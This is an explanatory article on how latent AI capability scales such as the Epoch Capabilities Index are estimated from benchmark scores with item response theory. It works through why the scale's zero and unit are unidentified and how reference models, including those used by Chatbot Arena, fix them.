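# Fixing the zero and unit of a latent AI capability scale: identification, anchor choices and the revision of past scores

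## From many benchmark scores to one capability number

A latent AI capability scale gives each AI model one number for its general capability. Nobody observes this capability directly, so researchers use a statistical model to estimate it from the AI model's results on many tests, each of which measures a particular skill, such as school mathematics or software repair. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes and updates. Like a temperature scale, a capability scale needs a zero and a unit, which its publisher has to choose. The choice affects every score on the scale and can change an AI model's published score long after the model's release.

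### Why single benchmarks are not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run an AI model on the tasks and report a single score, usually the percentage of correct answers. For example, GSM8K has school math problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has real software bugs that the model has to fix.

Any such set covers a limited band of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues observed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. The scores of the leading AI models crowd together near the top, and further improvement hardly shows. For example, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019. Scores also crowd together at the bottom. OpenAI's much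 earlier language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable than GPT.

Researchers respond to saturation by writing harder benchmarks, which creates a second problem. Older AI models have scores mostly on older benchmarks, and newer models mostly on newer ones. If one model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and another scores 40% on a hard one, determining which model is better requires an estimate of how much harder the second benchmark is.

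### The response equation

Educational testers met this problem first, with students who sat different exams. Their solution was item response theory, a family of statistical models which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, makes such students comparable even when the exams differ in difficulty. The theory puts the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question (the "item") on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer then depends on the gap between the two. Ho and colleagues carried the idea over to AI by putting an AI model in the place of the student and a whole benchmark in the place of the question. Their equation is

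score = σ(α(C − D))

with these symbols:

- C is the latent capability of the AI model, the unobserved number that the whole exercise aims to estimate.
- D is the benchmark difficulty, the capability at which a model has an expected score of 50%.
- α is the benchmark slope, which determines how fast the expected score rises with capability near the benchmark's difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

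This assumed relation between capability and expected score is called the response curve. For an AI model with C = 2 and a benchmark with D = 1 and α = 1.5, the gap C − D is 1, and multiplying it by the slope α gives 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.223, the expected score is 1/1.223, or about 82%. On the same benchmark, a model with C = 1 would be expected to score 50%, and one with C = 0 about 18%.

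Saturation follows from the same arithmetic. With C = 4 the expected score on this benchmark is 98.9%, and with C = 5 it is 99.8%. One unit of capability added 32 percentage points in the middle of the curve, but here it adds less than one point. A few ambiguous questions could hide a gain that small.

Benchmarks differ a good deal in slope. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. An AI model at 140 ECI points has an expected score of 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; at 150 points, it has expected scores of 59% and 72%. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more to do so on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark therefore separates models more sharply, but over a narrower range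 of capability.

The logistic shape is an assumption. Ho and colleagues assume that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard, and they use a logistic curve to smooth the transitions. Real benchmarks depart from this curve at both ends, because random guessing gives about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

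Ho and colleagues also apply item response theory differently from educational testers. Testers work from individual questions, each answered rightly or wrongly, whereas Ho and colleagues use the average score on a whole benchmark, because many benchmarks have no published question-by-question results. This lets them include far more benchmarks. But they acknowledge that a benchmark's weight then depends on how its makers packaged it. Splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence on the estimated capabilities, even if every answer stayed the same.

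### Fitting an incomplete table

Researchers have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from a table of scores, with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the cells are empty. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and 1,324 of the 6,802 cells, about one in five, held a score. From these scores they had to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, or 255 numbers in all.

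Fitting all of them together means searching for the values whose predicted scores come closest, across the whole table, to the scores the AI models obtained. Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusted these values to reduce the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores, with a mild penalty to discourage extreme values. The routine received no release dates or figures for training compute (the amount of calculation used to train each AI model), so the steady rise in estimated capabilities over time comes from the scores.

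The method can compare AI models that share no benchmark. For example, suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. Model X is tested only on the easy one and model Y only on the hard one, and both score 73%. A third model, Z, scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. Under the response equation, Z's capability is about 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark is about 2 units harder. A score of 73% corresponds to a capability about 1 unit above a benchmark's difficulty, so Y is about 2 units above X even though their scores are the same.

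X and Y can be compared only through Z. If Z's score on the hard benchmark were wrong, the comparison would be wrong too, and correcting that score would shift Y relative to X without any new test of either. In the real table, hundreds of overlapping scores provide such connections, and the fit has to compromise where they disagree. Because the method needs overlap most, Ho and colleagues left out every AI model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Epoch AI's current rule for the ECI is stricter. It requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation, since scores near the flat ends of the curve carry little information.

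The difficulty and slope of new, hard benchmarks are still hard to estimate. When few AI models do well on a benchmark, nearly all its scores lie near the bottom of the curve, where many combinations of difficulty and slope predict almost the same results. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and they give those estimates wide error bars.

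### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI introduced the ECI in October 2025 because saturation had made it harder to compare leading AI models by any single score, according to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. The index applies the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, which three researchers at Epoch AI wrote with two at Google DeepMind, to a table that Epoch AI keeps extending. The table still includes saturated benchmarks, and the older ones let the series reach back to early AI models. Epoch AI listed GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande among these in the discussion of its launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, as Barry explained in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026).

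People use the index mainly to follow the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024, after which the best ECI score grew about 90% faster. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, built part of a talk around the ECI, which he described as "a graph that tries to represent all of AI progress". Ho and colleagues also used their own capability estimates to study efficiency. Their central estimate was that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though estimates across the three model families they examined ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall.

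*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record score of 174 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which came second to Fable 5.2 on a different composite index (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

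A single number of this kind summarises a profile of strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the ECI to an IQ test, which aims at a broad underlying ability, and warns that a highly specialised AI model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. The leading models have profiles as well. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 170 points on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. (Astra's overall score stood at 166 in that edition of the index, against the 169 of November.)

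How much the summary loses depends on the benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the one-number model of Ho and colleagues accounted on average for 81% of the variation between AI models. But on SWE-bench Verified it underestimated the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and overestimated that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests recognising places from images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. The imperfect fit limits what C can mean, but choosing a zero and a unit is a separate problem, which would arise even if one number described every AI model perfectly.

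### Seven capabilities on the raw scale

Fitting the statistical model produces a list of capabilities on a raw scale, before any conversion to published numbers such as ECI points. The running example uses seven entries from the list of Ho and colleagues. The suffix "high" marks an AI model run at its high reasoning-effort setting.

| AI model | Developer | Raw capability C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | Anthropic | 1.40 |
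| GPT-4 (March 2023) | OpenAI | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Anthropic | 1.81 |
| o1-high | OpenAI | 2.28 |
| o3-high | OpenAI | 2.51 |
| GPT-5-high | OpenAI | 2.65 |

The order agrees with what users of these systems would expect, and the gaps can be compared. GPT-5-high is 1.05 units above GPT-4 and o1-high is 0.68 units above GPT-4, so o1-high covered about two thirds of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5-high. Ho and colleagues recommend that anyone who has used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 read the scale this way, in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps".

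The individual entries are harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues remark that it is not clear what an estimated capability of around 2.6 means for GPT-5. Using the response equation to explain it is circular. An AI model with C = 2.65 has an expected score of 50% on a benchmark with D = 2.65, but D comes from the same fit and is on the same scale. Epoch AI makes ECI values more concrete by publishing a curve for each benchmark that converts them back into expected scores, but it says that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves".

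The capability number differs between scales. Ho and colleagues got 2.65 for GPT-5-high after tying their raw scale to the WinoGrande benchmark. On the ECI scale, Epoch AI chose to set GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. A temperature of 2.65 degrees Celsius has a known unit and a known zero, the freezing point of water, but GPT-5-high's capability score of 2.65 still has neither.

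## Why the scores leave the zero and the unit free

Benchmark scores cannot determine the zero or unit of the capability scale, however many scores researchers collect. In the response equation, an expected score depends only on the product α(C − D). Many different sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes give the same products, so they predict the same scores and fit the data equally well.

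### A change of scale that alters no prediction

Take any fitted set of values, choose a number a and a positive number k, and replace

- every capability C by a + kC,
- every difficulty D by a + kD,
- every slope α by α/k.

The product for any AI model and any benchmark is then

(α/k) × [(a + kC) − (a + kD)] = (α/k) × k(C − D) = α(C − D).

The two a's cancel when we subtract a benchmark's difficulty from an AI model's capability, and the k that multiplies this gap cancels the k that divides the slope. Every AI model therefore keeps the same expected score on every benchmark.

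The earlier example had C = 2, D = 1 and α = 1.5, so the product α(C − D) was 1.5 and the expected score was 82%. With a = 100 and k = 10, the same model has C = 120, the benchmark has D = 110, and the slope α is 0.15. The gap is now 10, the product is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, and the expected score is again 82%. On this scale GPT-4 moves from 1.60 to 116.0, o1-high from 2.28 to 122.8 and GPT-5-high from 2.65 to 126.5.

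Suppose one team reports 2 for an AI model and another reports 120. Running more benchmarks could not resolve the difference, because each new benchmark would add its own difficulty and slope, with different values on the two scales. Two sets of parameter values are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for all possible data (van der Linden and Barrett, *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, 2015). A parameter is identified if no other value of it is observationally equivalent. An unidentified parameter has no consistent estimator, meaning that no estimation method converges on a true value as the data accumulate. A penalty on extreme values or a Bayesian prior can still select one of the equivalent sets, but according to *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter* (San Martín, Rolin and Castro, 2013), the result carries no empirical information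 about the unidentified parameter.

### Two free quantities and a direction

The proof shows that at least two quantities, a and k, are free. If every AI model has a score on one particular benchmark, there are no others, because fixing that benchmark's difficulty D and slope α determines everything else. The logistic curve rises everywhere, so each expected score corresponds to exactly one value x of the product α(C − D), and the AI model's capability is C = D + x/α. For any other benchmark, the corresponding product is a straight-line function of capability. Two AI models of different capability give two points on that line, which are enough to determine the benchmark's slope and difficulty.

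Van der Linden and Barrett prove the general result for two sets of values that predict the same probabilities through the same logistic response curve. Multiplying every ability and difficulty in the first set by one number u and adding another number v gives those in the second, and dividing the slopes by u gives the second set's slopes. The conversion of abilities and difficulties is affine, like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The proof covers a curve that also has a floor for lucky guesses, which the conversion leaves unchanged.

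Ho and colleagues fit 255 capabilities, difficulties and slopes, but the scores can determine at most 253 of them. They count 253 parameters when they compare different versions of their statistical model.

The direction of the scale must also be chosen. Ho and colleagues note that k can be any number except zero, so it can be negative. With a = 0 and k = −1, the example becomes C = −2, D = −1 and α = −1.5. The gap is −1, its product with α is again 1.5, and the expected score is still 82%. On this reversed scale, GPT-5-high has a capability of −2.65 and Claude 2.0 has −1.40, so the better model has the lower number. Every benchmark slope is negative because expected scores now fall as capability numbers rise.

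Requiring positive slopes rules out the mirrored scale, since a negative k would turn every positive slope negative. Requiring a positive slope for one benchmark is enough. Requiring it for all benchmarks also assumes that there is no benchmark on which more capable AI models do worse. The scale has only two possible directions, whereas a and k can each take infinitely many values.

### The same freedom in a linear factor model

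The indeterminacy does not come from the logistic curve. Psychologists often use a linear factor model, which explains a person's results on several tests by an unobserved factor. With capability as the factor, it reads

score = ν + λC + error,

where the intercept ν is the expected score at C = 0 and the loading λ is the number of points that one unit of capability adds. If a + kC replaces C, then λ/k must replace λ, and ν − aλ/k must replace ν. For an intercept of 20, a loading of 30 and a capability of 2, the expected score is 20 + 60 = 80. With a = 100 and k = 10, the capability is 120, the loading is 3 and the intercept is −280, and the expected score is −280 + 360 = 80.

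The expression inside the response curve, α(C − D), also has a loading and an intercept. It expands to αC − αD, so the loading is α and the intercept is −αD.

Researchers usually set the factor's mean to 0 and either its variance or one loading to 1, as Merkle, Winter and Fitzsimmons (2025) explain in *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis*. The resulting models fit equally well, and a formula converts the estimates of one into those of another. The paper studies questionnaires with ordered answers, such as ratings from one to five, which need more constraints. A model with p questions and m factors needs 2(p + m) constraints, two for each factor and two for each question. The questions need them because the model places an unobserved continuous response behind every rating, and that response also needs a zero and a unit. Benchmark percentages avoid these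 extra constraints because 0% and 100% already have a meaning.

### Elo ratings have a unit

Chess ratings and chatbot leaderboards based on human votes are computed from contests between two players. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that player i beats player j as σ(Cᵢ − Cⱼ). Adding 100 to every rating changes no gap and so no prediction, which leaves the zero free. The unit is not free, because the model has no slope to estimate that could offset a change of unit. If every rating doubled, a player who was 1 unit ahead, with a 73% chance of winning, would be 2 units ahead, with an 88% chance. Match results can show which prediction is right.

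Elo ratings use the same curve with a smaller unit, chosen so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected result of 91%. The 400 is also a convention, but it is part of the formula, so everyone who uses the formula gets the same unit, whichever players they rate.

Item response theory has the same special case in the Rasch model, where every question has a slope of 1. *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models* (Noventa, Ye and colleagues, 2024) states that adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty is then the only change that leaves the predictions the same, and that if the slopes can differ, the scale can also be stretched. Fixing one difficulty or one person's ability is enough to settle a Rasch scale.

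An AI index could define its unit by assuming that all benchmarks have a slope of 1. One unit of capability would then multiply the odds of success (the expected score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by about 2.7 on every benchmark. But actual benchmarks have different slopes. With the slopes that Epoch AI gives, ten ECI points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI likens the ECI to Elo in having no maximum, but Elo's unit is defined by the ten-to-one odds of a 400-point lead, and the ECI has no such ratio that holds across benchmarks.

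### When the scores fall into separate groups

Only two quantities are free if enough scores connect the table. Suppose researchers test one group of AI models on one set of benchmarks and a second group on another set, with no model or benchmark in common. They could stretch and shift all the values in the first group without changing the second group or any predicted score. Four quantities are then free, a zero and a unit for each group. A fitting routine would still return a capability for every model, but any difference between the groups would come from the starting values and the penalty.

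One shared AI model removes one of the four. In the earlier example, model Z connected model X, tested only on an easy benchmark, with model Y, tested only on a hard one. The conclusion that Y is 2 units above X also depended on both benchmarks having a slope of 1. Without that assumption, Z's 50% on the hard benchmark still means that the benchmark's difficulty equals Z's capability, but Y's 73% means that Y is 1/α units above Z, where α is the hard benchmark's unknown slope. If α is 1, Y is 1 unit above Z and 2 above X. If α is 2, Y is 0.5 units above Z and 1.5 above X. If α is 0.5, Y is 2 units above Z and 3 above X. The three models keep their order, but the scores don't determine how far ahead Y is.

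A second shared model determines the slope. Suppose X, which is 1 unit below Z, also takes the hard benchmark and scores 27%. This score corresponds to a product of about −1, and X is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, so the slope is 1. If X had scored 12%, the product would have been about −2 and the slope 2. This second model must differ from Z in capability, because a model with the same capability would give the same point on the curve.

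One shared benchmark can link the scales of two groups as well as two shared models can, because a benchmark has two parameters, difficulty and slope, while an AI model has only capability. The shared difficulty links the groups' zeros, and the shared slope links their units. This requires each group to have at least two models of different capability with scores on the shared benchmark. If only one model from the second group has a score on it, that score provides only one constraint, and the second group's unit stays free.

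| What the two groups share | Free quantities | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | A zero and a unit for each group |
| One AI model | 3 | One common zero and two units |
| Two AI models of different capability | 2 | The zero and unit of the joint scale |
| One benchmark, with its difficulty and slope estimable in both groups | 2 | The zero and unit of the joint scale |

Van der Linden and Barrett prove these minimum conditions for educational tests, where one common question or two common test takers are enough but one common test taker is not.

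These conditions assume exact scores. When scores are noisy and only a few of them connect a group to the rest, the group's unit is fixed in principle but poorly estimated. If X had scored 20% on the hard benchmark instead of 27%, the estimated slope would be about 1.4, and Y's lead over Z would shrink from 1 unit to about 0.7. Every other model scored only on the hard benchmark would move towards Z in the same proportion. Ho and colleagues tested how much overlap matters in their data by varying how many benchmarks a model needed for inclusion. The estimated capabilities stayed similar, but requiring fewer benchmarks produced more models with estimates much higher or lower than expected. Their table therefore seems well connected overall, but weakly connected at the models with few scores.

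A more flexible response curve can also add a free quantity. Test designers often give each multiple-choice question a floor, c, for the chance of a lucky guess. If all slopes are 1, the expected score is

(e^C + c·e^D) / (e^C + e^D).

Van der Linden and Barrett report a proof by Maris that this model has an additional indeterminacy. Adding a constant to e^C for every test taker, and subtracting it from both e^D and c·e^D for every question, leaves the numerator and denominator of the expected score unchanged. For example, e^C = 3, e^D = 2 and a floor c of 25% give an expected score of 3.5/5, or 70%. With a constant of 0.4, e^C becomes 3.4, e^D becomes 1.6 and the floor drops to about 6%, but the expected score is still 70%. A stronger test taker with e^C = 8 in the original version has an expected score of 85% in both. Because this change is not affine in C, fixing a zero and a unit in the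 usual way would not remove the indeterminacy, but setting the floor in advance does, for instance at 25% for questions with four options.

### Two fits, two scales

Educational testing companies run into the indeterminacy every time they estimate a statistical model on new data. They then have to convert one fit's values into those of another, which is called linking. Van der Linden and Barrett ask why linking should be necessary, since item response theory already has separate parameters for people and questions and so would seem to allow for differences between two tests by itself.

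They argue that linking corrects a side effect of making the model identified. Each predicted score restricts the parameters to certain combinations, but even all the predicted scores together leave a set of equivalent solutions. Adding a condition, such as a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, singles out one of them. A second fit, with other people or other questions, has a different set of solutions, so the same condition generally gives different values for the questions that the two fits share.

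They demonstrate this with simulated data. Two tests shared 20 questions, and 10,000 simulated people took each test. The first group had a lower average ability and a wider spread. Each fit set its own group's mean to 0 and standard deviation to 1. One shared question had a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of −2 in the simulation. The first fit gave it a slope of 2.61 and a difficulty of −0.84, and the second gave it 2.16 and −1.73. The estimates differ because each fit took its zero and unit from a different group of people.

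An affine transformation reconciles the two results. Van der Linden and Barrett used all 20 shared questions to estimate a stretch of 1.226 and a shift of −0.684. Transforming the first fit's difficulty of −0.84 gives 1.226 × (−0.84) − 0.684, or about −1.71, close to the second fit's −1.73. Dividing the first fit's slope by 1.226 gives 2.13, close to the second fit's 2.16. The remaining differences are estimation error. The calculation needs only the two sets of values for the shared questions, so it would work even without knowing the conditions each fit used.

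AI capability scales have the same problem. Ho and colleagues say they fix two quantities because the indeterminacy makes it hard to compare fits to more or less data. Van der Linden and Barrett's result implies that fixing two quantities does not by itself make two fits comparable. The scales agree if the conditions refer to a benchmark or AI model that both fits contain and give it the same values each time. If a condition refers to something that differs between the fits, such as the average of the models in the table, the scale can change even when the condition is worded the same way.

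### Equal intervals depend on the response curve

All of these results keep the logistic response curve as it is. If the curve may change too, much more than a zero and a unit is free. Let T = e^C be a new capability number and E = e^D a new difficulty. The response equation becomes

score = T^α / (T^α + E^α).

For C = 2, D = 1 and α = 1.5, T is 7.39 and E is 2.72. The expected score is 20.1/(20.1 + 4.5), or 82%, as before. If we re-express all capabilities and difficulties with any other increasing function and build its inverse into the response curve, every prediction again stays the same, so no dataset could favour one version over the other.

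The distances between AI models change with the choice of scale. On the raw scale, o1-high is about two thirds of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5-high. One other scale with exactly the same fit puts it about halfway, and another puts it about three quarters of the way.

| Scale | GPT-4 | o1-high | GPT-5-high | Share of the distance covered by o1-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.60 | 2.28 | 2.65 | 65% |
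| e^C | 4.95 | 9.78 | 14.15 | 52% |
| 1 − e^(−C) | 0.798 | 0.898 | 0.929 | 76% |

Psychometricians have long known this. In *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, Lord (1975) found that harder questions tended to have steeper logistic curves in all six datasets available to him. He called this an "unpleasant situation" and removed it by transforming the ability scale. Stretching the upper part of a scale, for instance, flattens the curves of the hard questions there. Lord preferred the new scale for convenience, because it separated slope from difficulty, but the transformation did not change the answers in the data. Noventa and colleagues use separate terms for the two kinds of freedom. They call different parameter values within one statistical model "unidentifiable" and different mathematical forms that give the same probabilities "empirically indistinguishable".

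The data still partly constrain the spacing, and Birnbaum worked out how much in *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968). With only one question, a researcher can choose any increasing response curve, because the choice defines the ability scale. Once that scale is defined, the researcher has to find the second question's curve empirically. Similarly, one AI benchmark's curve can be logistic by definition, but whether all the others are logistic on the same scale is an empirical question. If they are, that scale is unique up to an affine transformation. On the e^C scale, the curves then form an equally regular family with a different formula. The equal intervals of C therefore depend on choosing the logistic family for its simplicity.

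Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so that "in theory" a ten-point jump should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. The jumps are equal in the response equation, where ten points multiply the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI at either place on the scale. But they can be very unequal by other measures of progress. Epoch AI itself gives the example of an AI model's time horizon, which the research organisation METR measures as the length of the tasks the model can complete, counted in human working time. When the ECI started, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that relation held over the whole range and the horizon were 1 minute at 100 points, it would be 4 minutes at 110, about 4.3 hours at 140 and about 17 hours at 150. Both jumps quadruple the horizon, but the first adds 3 minutes and the second adds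 nearly 13 hours.

Ho and colleagues also tried a straight-line response curve in Appendix E.4, with slope α and scores limited to between 0% and 100%. They compared it with the logistic curve by cross-validation, which tests each model on scores left out of the fit. The two did about equally well. The straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic for 86.4%, but the logistic did slightly better on two standard criteria for comparing models.

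So the scores do not determine even this choice of curve, which affects the spacing. With a logistic curve, raising a score from 90% to 95% takes about 3.7 times as much additional capability as raising it from 50% to 55%, whereas with the straight line the two gains take the same amount. The effect on estimated capabilities is probably smaller than this suggests, because most AI models have some scores in the middle range, where the logistic curve is nearly straight. The two versions also differ only modestly, since both assume that a benchmark's score rises steadily with C over most of its range, whether the benchmark is easy or hard. The e^C version is unlike either of them, yet it would fit the scores exactly as well as the logistic one.

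### Can equal units be tested?

Psychometricians disagree about whether item response theory produces equal intervals. *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012), a review for social scientists who use test scores to evaluate schools and policies, finds "many confusing and contradictory statements" on this question and holds that the theory does produce them under the right conditions. The best argument for this view comes from additive conjoint measurement, which the psychologists Luce and Tukey introduced in 1964. It derives equal units from the order of the results alone, without assuming a shape for the curve.

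Davison, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes*, set out its four axioms. Two of them are technical: solvability requires that the values of each quantity lie evenly or densely enough, and the Archimedean principle rules out infinite differences. The other two can be checked in a table of scores:

- Single cancellation requires a consistent order. If one AI model beats another on some benchmark, it must do at least as well on all of them, and if one benchmark is easier than another for some model, it must not be harder for any other.
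- Double cancellation concerns three models and three benchmarks. If model 1 on benchmark 2 scores at least as high as model 2 on benchmark 1, and model 2 on benchmark 3 scores at least as high as model 3 on benchmark 2, then model 1 on benchmark 3 must score at least as high as model 3 on benchmark 1.

Double cancellation follows if a score depends only on the sum of a model's capability and a benchmark's easiness. The two conditions are then inequalities between such sums. When they are added, model 2's capability and benchmark 2's easiness appear on both sides and cancel, leaving the third inequality. A table that violates double cancellation therefore could not come from any such sum, whatever the response curve.

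If a table satisfies all four axioms, we can compare steps in capability by the difficulty they offset. Suppose the step from model P to model Q offsets the move from an easy benchmark to a medium one, so that Q scores on the medium benchmark what P scored on the easy one. If the step from R to S offsets the same move, the two steps are equal, and this equality does not depend on the logistic curve. This answers the objection that equal intervals are pure convention, but some convention remains, because the ratio e^C/e^D orders scores correctly wherever C − D does. On the ratio scale, steps that offset the same difficulty have equal ratios instead of equal differences.

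According to Davison and colleagues, researchers who checked the axioms directly on human test data had to make many comparisons for each dataset, and the data passed some of them and failed others. The check would be even harder for AI benchmarks, because double cancellation needs six particular cells of the table for each set of three models and three benchmarks, and about four fifths of the cells in the table of Ho and colleagues are empty.

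The ECI also violates the axioms in a way that better data would not fix, because its benchmarks have different slopes. Davison and colleagues cite a 1977 result by Brogden that the expected scores of a Rasch model satisfy the axioms, but those of a model with different slopes do not. For example, WeirdML is easier than ARC-AGI for an AI model at 140 ECI points but harder for one at 150, and this reversal violates single cancellation. Giving all benchmarks the same slope would restore the axioms, but the statistical model could then not represent how differently these two benchmarks respond to capability. As long as the ECI uses different slopes, its equal intervals depend on the logistic curve.

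## Fixing the scale with reference models

A simple way to choose a zero and a unit is to decide in advance what certain AI models will score. These reference models keep their published scores in every edition, and the publisher places all other models relative to them. Chatbot Arena needs only one reference model because its ratings already have a unit, but the ECI needs two to set both the zero and the unit.

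### One reference model in Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site first used online Elo, which starts every model at the same rating and moves points from the loser to the winner after each vote, so the average rating never changes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates all the ratings together and produced much more stable ones. But a Bradley–Terry fit determines only the gaps between models' ratings, so the site needed a rule for setting the zero.

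If the reference model has raw capability C_R and a fixed rating R, any other model's rating is

rating = R + (400 / ln 10) × (C − C_R).

The factor 400 / ln 10, about 174 points per raw unit, comes from Elo's convention that a 400-point gap corresponds to ten-to-one odds. The site's code, as reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), contains both the 400 and the 10. That code, from the public FastChat repository, at first fixed LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model, at 800 points, and later fixed Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, from the French company Mistral AI, at 1114 instead.

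Suppose a fit gives Mixtral a raw capability of 0.5 and another model 1.5. The other model's rating is then 1114 + 174 = 1288. If the next fit gives 0.7 and 1.7, the rating is still 1288, because the formula uses only the gap between the two capabilities.

An error in the reference model's estimated capability shifts every other model's rating by the same amount. If Mixtral's raw capability is estimated 0.05 too high, every other model's rating is 8.7 points too low. This error doesn't change the gaps among the other models or the predictions for contests without Mixtral.

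Changing the reference model need not change any rating. Since 1114 is not a round number, the site probably kept roughly the rating Mixtral already had on the old scale. From then on, new votes could move LLaMA-13B's rating but not Mixtral's. LMArena, the company that now runs the site, has since replaced the FastChat code with a package called Arena-Rank. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, records several changes of method but no change of reference model.

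### Two reference models in the ECI

Fixing only one reference model's score would leave the ECI without a unit. If only Claude 3.5 Sonnet were fixed at 130, a model with raw capability C could score 130 + k(C − 1.81) for any positive k. GPT-5-high would score 138.4 with k = 10 and 172 with k = 50.

A second reference model of different capability determines k. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, to put the values "in a convenient range". If C_A is the raw capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and C_B that of GPT-5, the published score is

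E = 130 + 20 × (C − C_A) / (C_B − C_A).

The fraction is a model's position between the two reference models. It is 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1 for GPT-5 and 0.5 for a model halfway between them. The rule also fixes the direction of the scale, because the more capable reference model gets the higher number.

The reference models are at 1.81 and 2.65 in Ho and colleagues' raw list. The gap is 0.84, so one raw unit is 20/0.84, or about 23.8 ECI points. In the notation of the previous section, k is 23.8 and a is 130 − 23.8 × 1.81, or 86.9. The raw zero, the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark, is therefore 86.9 ECI points.

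The third column of the following table gives the results of applying the rule to the seven models. The last two columns give the values Epoch AI published in an early edition and in a 2026 edition, the latter with 90% intervals.

| AI model | Raw capability C | Converted to ECI points | Early edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.9 | 119.5 (113.4–123.8) |
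| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.7 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 129.0 | 128.4 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| o1-high | 2.28 | 141.2 | 140.7 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3-high | 2.51 | 146.7 | 144.3 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-5-high | 2.65 | 150 | 149.6 | 150 |

(The two published values for GPT-4o are those of its May 2024 version. The 2026 edition has one value per model, whatever the reasoning setting.)

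The converted values are close to the published ones, and all five that the rule does not fix lie inside the 2026 intervals. The largest difference is 2.4 points, for o3 in the early edition. Different data probably explain most of it, since the early edition used 1,123 results from 147 models, fewer of each than Ho and colleagues had. The early edition also set GPT-5 at medium reasoning to 150, but setting GPT-5 at high reasoning to 150 instead would raise o3 only from 144.3 to 144.5. Rounding in the raw list accounts for at most a few tenths of a point.

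The conversion also applies to trends. Ho and colleagues found that the best available models improved by about 0.55 raw units a year, or about 13 ECI points. The 2026 edition gives 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues also fitted METR's time horizon as proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is capability. The horizon therefore doubles with every 0.19 raw units, or about 4.5 ECI points, which agrees with Epoch AI's rough figure of five.

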